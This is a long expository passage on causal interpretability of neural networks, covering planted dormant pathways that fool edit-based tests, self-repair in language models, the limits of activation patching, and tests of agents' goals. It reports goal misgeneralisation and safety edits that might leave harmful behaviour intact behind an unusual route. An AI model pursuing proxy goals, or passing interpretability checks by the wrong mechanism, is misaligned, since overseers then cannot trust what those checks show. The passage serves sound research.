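It is hard to check whether an edit worked through a dormant pathway, because nobody knows where such pathways are in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted their own in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

Each planted unit activates only when its input exceeds the highest value that input reaches on any test prompt. The planted units are therefore inactive on all the test prompts, but an edit can activate them. Liu and Chen could then disable the units and rerun the edit. If the decision changed back, the edit had changed it through a planted pathway.

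The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In three of the four designs, an active pathway pushes individual units outside their natural ranges. In the fourth, the pathway works through 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

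Liu and Chen first tried to detect these false successes by measuring how far the edited state was from natural states. They also reran each edit while keeping the activity of every unit in the later layers within its range on natural inputs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer largely disappeared, the edit had probably relied on unusual activity. In a variant of this test, they first moved the later states closer to similar natural states.

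The table gives each test's score on successful edits. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Single units leave their natural range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Keeping later units within range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
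| Moving later states closer to natural ones first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so edits that worked through planted pathways tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Tests of later layers did much better but became unreliable when every unit stayed within its range.

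DAS made heavy use of the planted pathways when trained on a model that contained them. On the pronoun task, with the three designs that push units out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways. With the fourth design, the share was 6% to 25%. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 for the first three designs, but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS apparently uses whichever route is easiest, and Liu and Chen had made the planted routes easy by giving them strong effects. Because the shortcuts were planted, these figures don't measure how often shortcuts exist.

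In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5% for the pronoun task and the same three designs. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help much when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on that task still relied on planted pathways.

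### How often does this happen in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen also looked for signs of dormant pathways in the same four models without planted units. They counted successful edits whose effect shrank by more than the size of a typical natural preference when later units had to stay within range. On every task, these made up at most 0.8% of successes for ordinary DAS, whole-state patching and similar edits, and Qwen2.5-7B had none.

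They found more when they kept DAS from using the direction it had found before or the main directions in which the states vary. With this restriction, about 30% of the successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 in one version and 47 of 155 in another). They found no such cases in GPT-2 or Pythia under the same restriction, including among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B.

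The Qwen result is less clear than it may seem. The neurons involved are normally active, not dormant, and were driven beyond their usual range. Forcing them back within range may also have disturbed later layers and so exaggerated the dependence. Liu and Chen describe these edits only as candidates for a wrong mechanism.

The low figures are also weaker evidence than they look. On models with planted pathways, the same count detected 80% to 94% of false successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. So the ordinary edits in these experiments rarely depended on single units with unusual values, but they could have depended on unusual combinations that the count missed.

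### Control and ordinary decisions

A successful edit shows that someone can control the decision by changing the internal state in this way, but not that the system normally decides this way. The system does so only if ordinary changes in the feature change the same part of the state and the feature influences the decision through that change. DAS can produce the expected answer when neither condition holds, and so can the unrestricted maps that succeeded on untrained models.

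Sometimes people only want to control a model's behavior. Engineers can change a fact in a language model by editing the weights of one MLP, and Makelov and colleagues accept that an edit meant to change the model may work through a dormant pathway. But the edit's success doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in that MLP. Earlier researchers were puzzled that such edits worked even in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored, and dormant pathways offer an explanation.

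The difference matters more when the aim is to make a model safer. Suppose engineers train an edit until a model stops giving dangerous instructions. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the edit might suppress this behaviour through a route the model does not normally use for it, and leave the usual route in place. They have not tested this, and their measurements do not cover edits of that kind. If an edit works this way, the behaviour could return in a situation where the edit has less effect.

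## Why can an internal test miss a feature that the system uses?

An internal edit can also change the decision too little. Suppose a robot reverses its turn when the fruit is moved, but not when an engineer edits the unit that encodes the fruit's position. Later layers may not use that unit, or they may use it but also receive the fruit's position by other routes that the edit left unchanged.

### A robot with three copies

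The robot now has three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, that all equal F, and the score is their sum. The fruit is on the right, and the engineer copies in unit values from a run with the fruit on the left.

| Units copied | State | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, +1, +1) | +3 | right |
| h1 | (−1, +1, +1) | +1 | right |
| h1 and h2 | (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | left |
| All three | (−1, −1, −1) | −3 | left |

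Moving the fruit produces the last row. An engineer who edited the units one at a time would see three right turns and might conclude that the robot ignores the fruit. The score is more informative because it falls by 2 after each single edit, but it falls by 6 when the fruit moves, since 4 points of that effect do not pass through the edited unit.

An input test can miss a feature for the same reason if the input indicates that feature in more than one place. If a bank changes "Gerald" to "Geraldine" on a form but leaves "Mr", the decision may not change even though the bank's model uses gender.

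### Two rocks and a window

Philosophers encountered this problem when they tried to define causation by what would have happened without the cause. David Lewis defined an event e as causally dependent on an event c when e would occur if c occurred, and would not occur if c did not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*).

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock alone would break it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's would still have broken the window, and vice versa. The breaking therefore depends on neither throw. But Andreas and Günther point out in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that nobody wants to say it had no cause. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

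In a variation, Suzy's rock knocks Billy's off course in mid-air, so only hers hits the window. Her throw clearly caused the damage, but the window would have broken without it. This is called pre-emption. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) describes it as a case where a "backup" cause would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not.

Interventionists handle pre-emption by holding other variables fixed. If Billy's rock still missed, as it actually did, removing Suzy's throw would save the window. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer 2021) distinguishes causes of this kind from simpler ones, where changing the cause alone would prevent the effect.

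Overdetermination requires a larger departure from the facts. If we hold Billy's throw as it was, his rock breaks the window anyway, so we have to suppose that he did not throw. Woodward's definition of a direct cause permits this because it allows the other variables to take any possible values. If we hold h2 at +1 and h3 at −1, changing h1 from +1 to −1 moves the score from +1 to −1 and reverses the turn. Each copy is therefore a direct cause of the turn. However, no position of the fruit makes the copies disagree, so the experimenter has to put the network in an unnatural state, which may activate a dormant pathway.

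Philosophers still disagree about these cases. In *The Intransitivity of Causation* (2001), Christopher Hitchcock defended an account based on holding variables fixed, but in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason* (2007) he found no existing solution entirely satisfactory. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* objects that adding an inessential variable to the model changes the verdicts of many such accounts. The robot example has a similar problem. If we treat the robot's three units as one variable, the redundancy disappears, and changing that variable reverses the turn.

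These difficulties concern only the units. Moving the fruit changes all three copies at once, so the robot counts as using the fruit's position under the simplest version of the definition.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests on networks have these problems too. Redundancy is common in networks, which often work almost as well after engineers remove many of their parts. Editing one component at a time will therefore tend to miss some of the causes.

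Mueller says that in a case of pre-emption, single edits would reveal the main component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, single edits reveal neither component, just as the window still breaks if only one of the two people stays at home.

He also argues that effects do not pass reliably along chains. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have survived without it. Similarly, a unit in a network can have almost no effect on the output even if it strongly affects a second unit that strongly affects the output.

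Dependence passes along a chain from A through B to C if A can bring about every value that B can take and every route from A to C goes through B. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads often meet these conditions. The state of a whole layer is more likely to meet them, but it is hard to interpret.

A test that looks only at the final output can miss how a network builds a feature. In the language model Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a component that helps continue lists such as "1, 2, 3", but their diagram showed nothing leading to it. Mueller used the component's activity, rather than the next word, as the effect variable and found a chain of components that responded to individual numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences. Other components in the results responded to numbered citations, which may reflect the test texts more than counting.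 Including every local cause would soon make the diagram unreadable.

### Can we live with the misses?

One objection Mueller considers is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. He replies that networks may store some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, in which case the misses would be systematic. A list of a network's features could then leave out the ones it stores most redundantly.

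The other objection is that networks have graded effects. Suzy's rock either breaks the window or doesn't, but editing one of the robot's copies lowers the score from 3 to 1. Mueller answers that graded effects can also shrink along a chain, and that researchers usually set a threshold and discard any effect below it.

How much a graded measure helps depends on which one we choose. Suppose the robot's score is 5·(h1 + h2 + h3) and the logistic function turns it into the probability of a right turn. Editing one copy lowers the score from 15 to 5, which is easy to see, but lowers the probability only from almost 100% to 99.3%. Moving the fruit lowers the probability to almost zero.

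Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each remains detectable. But there was already evidence of pre-emption.

### Removing a layer from Chinchilla

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) provide much of that evidence in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla 1,209 prompts about facts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's top-ranked next word. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

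For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer lowered the score of the preferred word by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect a drop at least that large, because later layers might rely on the replaced layer too. But when McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some of the later MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. The later compensation matched a layer's direct contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance.

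This model showed such self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models in several families and found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. For some words, the model compensated for more than it had lost, so removing the head improved the prediction.

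### Does anything take over?

Rushing and Nanda describe one cause of self-repair that doesn't require any part of the model to detect the damage and respond to it. Before a language model produces its output, it divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the rest of the state is divided by a smaller number and comes out larger. They roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

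Other components partly cancel the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 10 points to a word's score and a later component subtracts 7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair in GPT-2 small's name task (the one with Juana, Kristi and the mango) to two heads that normally lower the right answer's score.

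Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of effects already present in the undamaged model. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and moved the main neurons for that judgement step by step from their normal values to their values for the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had effects that changed steadily with the size of the edit, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should do nothing at first and then jump. Of these 68, 52 changed in the direction that offsets the edit. Straight lines fitted to three sizes of edit predicted the effects at sizes in between fairly well. This is good evidence that backups don't switch on suddenly in that task, although Ahmad and colleagues chose components connected with words for truth and falsity. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's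 name task, where seven of the ten heads that their edit could reach changed steadily with its size, all in the direction that offsets it.

If a counterweight explains the small effect, the internal test has correctly measured the head's total effect as 3 points. But if a backup explains it, the test has missed a second route that can produce the same decision.

Some heads in GPT-2 small supply a second route to the correct name, whether or not they switch on suddenly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that write the correct name. The model's preference for that name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight other heads tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their usual outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that, after ten heads were removed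 from the larger GPT-2 XL, parts other than the known suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. Removing heads outright cannot show whether those parts switched on or had been responding in proportion all along.

### When one part's effect depends on another

An experimenter can corrupt one part of an ordinary run, or restore one part in a run on a corrupted input. The two tests can disagree. For the robot that turned right if either of two units was positive, restoring one unit changed the turn, but corrupting one did not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that if the answer needs both parts, corrupting one changes the answer, but restoring only one does not. For example, completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" needs both words.

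Both tests miss the feature in the robot with three copies if we look only at the robot's turn. The robot needs two copies to agree, so corrupting only one does not change a right turn, and restoring only one does not bring the right turn back.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between the two tests. C is how far the score falls when one part is corrupted in a clean run, and R is how far it rises when the same part is restored in a corrupted run. They call C − R the interaction, because it shows how much the part's effect depends on the rest of the network. The interaction is zero for the robot's score because each copy adds the same amount whatever the others do.

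In GPT-2 small's name task, restoring the most important name-writing head raises the score by 2.575, but corrupting it lowers the score by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. Switching from the restoration test to the more common corruption test moves this head from 1st to 12th of 144, and moves four backup heads from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th. The restoration test, in turn, nearly misses heads that detect the repeated name, because they have an effect only when later heads are working.

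Heads can interact so strongly that corrupting more of them lowers the score less. Corrupting the 26 heads that researchers consider responsible for the task lowers the score by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 lowers it by 3.68. The other 118 heads help when those 26 are working, but push the output towards the wrong name when the 26 are corrupted.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar internal states, and zero when the rest of the network responds linearly. On a grammar task where the inputs differed in one word, the two tests ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the inputs were less similar, the correlation was 0.15. But inputs can also be too closely matched. Swapping only the names hides several heads that matter for detecting that a name occurs twice.

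Patching one site at a time can miss an interaction between sites, however often we do it. Suppose a site b normally copies an earlier site a, whose ordinary value is a₀, and add the term (a − a₀)(b − a) to the output. If we patch only a, b copies the new value and the second factor is zero, and if we patch only b, a stays at a₀ and the first factor is zero. The term can therefore change the output only when we patch both. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how common such terms could be in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, assuming that sites affect each other linearly and the output is a polynomial of degree three or less. Single patches leave 3 of the 10 dimensions of possible explanations untested with two sites, and 40 of 56 with five sites.

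An interaction that a test can't detect may be small. Kadu and colleagues changed an earlier attention head in GPT-2 small during the name task, then remeasured a later head's effect. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to patch several sites together, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups in all. Patching a whole layer avoids the search and includes every copy of the feature that passes through that layer, but it doesn't show where the copies are. Researchers can narrow the search by guessing which components do similar work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) suggests starting with neighbouring layers, because most either-is-enough pairs in the name task were in neighbouring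 layers.

Gong and colleagues propose a search for backups that needs less computation. They remove the known main heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. This takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that tested only the undamaged model. But the experimenter has to know the main heads first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

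Freezing later parts at their ordinary values prevents them from compensating. Recording those values takes only one extra run, but if every later part is frozen, the test measures only what the edited part sends directly to the output. A head that affects the output only through later heads will then appear to do nothing. The experimenter can instead let the edit reach one chosen later part at a time, but then has to test many routes. Freezing also doesn't help with the robot with three copies, because the other two units did not react to the edit.

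Mueller recommends varying the inputs and testing both by corrupting parts and by restoring them. Running both tests roughly doubles the work. Varied inputs help if some of them make the copies disagree. Suppose each of the robot's three units gets the fruit's position from its own camera, and someone shows one camera a picture of fruit on the left while the real fruit is on the right. The score is now 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and editing either of the other units reverses the turn. But to set this up, the engineer has to suspect that there are several cameras. In a trained network, the copies may have no separate inputs, and some may lie in circuits that nobody has found, as may be the case in a maze-navigating network.

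## What do these tests show about the goals a system pursues?

A test can show that an agent uses the position of a piece of cheese without showing that it is trying to reach the cheese, since it could be using the position to stay away. For example, a reversed robot could have the score −(2·h1 + h2), which is the original robot's score with the opposite sign. Moving the fruit, or copying h1 from a run with the fruit on the other side, reverses the turn of both robots. Both therefore use the fruit's position, but one drives towards the fruit and the other drives away from it.

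We can tell whether these robots are pursuing something as a goal from the direction they turn. In a maze, the direction of a single move may not be enough, because the shortest path to the cheese can begin with a step away from it. We therefore have to test whether the agent reaches the cheese in mazes that require different moves. Many of the features a system uses are not goals. For example, a maze-solving agent has to use the positions of the walls, but we wouldn't say it is trying to reach them.

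### Measuring pursuit by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal by how well the goal predicts its behaviour. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse is an imperfect cheese-seeker can give each step towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. An observer who assumes nothing gives it 0.5. The measure is the difference between their average log probabilities:

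0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

For longer tasks, the measurement requires a model of what an imperfect cheese-seeker would do. For each average level of success the agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. They then keep whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour. A clumsy agent can therefore get a positive score, while an agent with no influence over the outcome always gets zero.

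A mouse that went *away* from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for an agent that does worse than chance.

One argument for using behaviour alone comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. On this view, how the system works inside doesn't matter, so two systems with different mechanisms can have the same goal. The approach can also be applied to systems whose weights are secret.

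However, the score cannot distinguish between goals that coincide in every observed situation, such as reaching the fruit and reaching a lamp that always hangs above it.

### Acting for the sake of an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using another test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently when that outcome was guaranteed whatever it did.

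In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will do so.

Moving the cheese changes something that comes before the agent's decision, whereas guaranteeing that the agent gets the cheese fixes something that normally comes after it. The guarantee will therefore change the agent's behaviour only if the agent knows about it or has learned to act under it.

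An outcome can count as intended even if it is only a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get coffee beans, because it wouldn't fetch any if it already had them. We can separate means from ends by guaranteeing each outcome in turn and checking whether the robot still pursues the other. It will still make coffee if it already has beans, but it has no reason to fetch beans if the coffee is already made.

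A test that guarantees one outcome at a time can miss an intention, much as editing only one of several copies of a feature can fail to show that the system uses it. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. If she were sure to get the deduction whether or not she gave, she might still give for her other reasons. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes, none of them unnecessary, that would change the decision if all were guaranteed.

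Applying the definition to behaviour requires further assumptions. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy in every altered environment, and it must change its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

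The test can give the wrong answer if the edit does more than guarantee the outcome. In one experiment, a user asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and mentioned C-4, so either change could explain the refusal. A useful control would be to mention C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it.

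### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

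Ward and colleagues apply their definition to this result. The agent kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin. Putting the coin in front of an agent makes it easy to get, though, but does not guarantee that the agent gets it. A closer test would be to train an agent that can tell when it already has the coin, and see whether it still goes to where the coin would have been.

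The agent that ran past the coin may still have used the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it. The real agent missed the coin less often than that, even when the coin was always at the end of its training levels. By Woodward's definition, a small influence of this kind is enough to count as using the position, but it is poor evidence that the agent's goal was to reach the coin.

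If the agent was not pursuing the coin, it might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between these two goals. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which supports "move right".

The critic, a different part of the same system, seemed to give high values to positions near the wall. During training, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the policy learns from these estimates. In the example that Langosco and colleagues plot, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. In a separate test, whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would therefore have predicted that the agent would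 stop at the wall.

Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it.

### The cheese or the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks using behavioural and internal tests. The network had 3.5 million parameters and chose its moves from a picture of the whole maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

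When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. To find out what affected the choice, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They call the square where the routes split the decision square.

Three features helped to predict whether the network would reach the cheese:

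- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were longer. A statistical model that used all three features predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" was correct in 71.4%, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors.

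An agent that planned its route well would base its decisions on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues suggest that a short straight-line distance to the cheese makes the network more likely to pursue it. The evidence is modest, because leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it much more, to 75.9%.

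Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The predictions are evidence that its choice depends on the maze, but they do not establish how many goals it has. A single goal that gave some value to both places, and less to distant cheese, could produce a similar pattern.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its internal state consists of 128 channels. Each is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese, with high values near its location.

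They tested these channels with interchange interventions in 200 mazes. When they copied in the channels' values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. When the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases.

The difference between 40% and 11% is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's location through these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else, or that values from one maze do not always fit with the rest of the state in another. We should not expect the first figure to be 100%, because cheese in a new place may require the same move, and the network sometimes ignores cheese. Ideally, we would compare the 40% with how often the move changes when someone moves the real cheese to the same place.

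In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, copying values from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner made the network go to where that cheese had been. When the copied location was far from the corner, the network tended to ignore it, as it tends to ignore real cheese there. The direction of these changes suggests that the copied values stand in for the cheese and don't merely disrupt the network's choices.

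The effects were much smaller on average. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, copying values for the 11 channels from mazes with the cheese in random places changed the network's move probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues accept that this effect is weaker than they would expect if the original 11 channels only tracked cheese. But many squares in a maze leave little choice about where to go, so the changes at junctions are probably larger than the average.

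### Steering the network

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and set one of the 32,768 numbers in the internal state to +5.5, at the target's position in channel 55. The network often went to the target. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. It was harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

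Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find, which would fit with the redundancy we have seen in other networks. But the hand-made edits may also have been poor imitations of cheese, since a single value of +5.5 might not resemble the pattern that real cheese produces. We therefore can't infer from the difference in effect how much of the influence goes through other channels.

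A further experiment illustrates the difference between changing an agent's goal and changing what it perceives. Mini and colleagues ran the network at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference between the two internal states the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network solved the maze made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In several mazes, the network then behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The edit therefore seems mostly to have hidden the cheese at one location rather than changed the network's goal. Adding the vector had no effect on the network's pursuit of cheese.

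They made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the path reached further into the corner. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. These results show that someone can influence which place the network heads for, but not that the network normally chooses between the two places by raising or lowering a single quantity.

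### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a map of a grid as text, with symbols for walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

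Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves it made that were not on a shortest path to the goal, 75% took it closer to the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

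The model's tendency to move towards the key suggests that it uses the key's position even when it should not matter. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained at length how keys open doors, even for grids without a door. The 67.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have taken that path anyway.

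An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests behaved similarly. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Neither result establishes that the agent pursues keys for their own sake. Ward's definition suggests a further test for GPT-OSS-20B, whose prompt includes a line showing whether the agent is carrying a key. An experimenter could change this line to "yes" and leave the useless key on the map. If the model then ignored the key, its goal was probably to have a key. If it still went to the key, it may just be pursuing the symbol on the map.

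Most of this study's evidence about the model's internal states comes from probes. A non-linear probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares in a grid and found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues then computed the best moves on this decoded map. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the decoded one. The researchers take this to mean that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

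The evidence for this idea is indirect. Some mistakes would look correct on an inaccurate map by chance, and overall about 87% of the model's moves were correct on the real map, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

Arghal and colleagues tried some interchange interventions, using pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that the best move differed. Copying states at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while copying them at all layers at once always did. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have. Copying every layer at once does not show where the information is, and neither does copying a whole layer. The single-layer failures may only mean that the goal's position also reaches the decision by other routes.

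### The same goal with different beliefs

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that observers may be unable to predict an agent's decision in a new situation even if they know exactly what it is trying to achieve. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, and that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best.

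In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%. Doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions about these patients.

| Situation | Treatment A helps | Treatment B helps |
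|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to the other model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose A, although both have the goal of helping as many patients as possible.

The data allow this because they do not show how 60% of the original patients would respond if their blood pressure changed. The other 40% already had the new blood pressure. Treatment B helped all of them, and treatment A helped half. If all of the remaining 60% would respond to A and none to B, A would help 80% of patients and B only 40%. If all of them would respond to B and none to A, A would help 20% and B would help everyone. So B could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better.

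The reverse inference is uncertain too. If the system chose A for the new patients, we could not tell whether it had an unexpected goal or only an unexpected belief about blood pressure.

The range widens if the agent may have learned a proxy goal, one that correlated with success in training but differs from it. Suppose we know only that at least 90% of recoveries also count as successes under the proxy. From the agent's point of view, B could then be as much as 64 points worse than A. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, we can't infer anything about the agent's preference from the data.

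Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range if its model is correct there too, which is a reason to use behavioural interventions. For example, giving some patients the second drug and watching what the system chooses would answer the question for those patients. But no one can test every situation, and some of the situations that matter most are dangerous to create. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but we know nothing about how it changed, we cannot rule out any decision. Internal tests might help by showing which causal model the agent has, if someone can find that model in the network.

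### How precisely can we state a goal?

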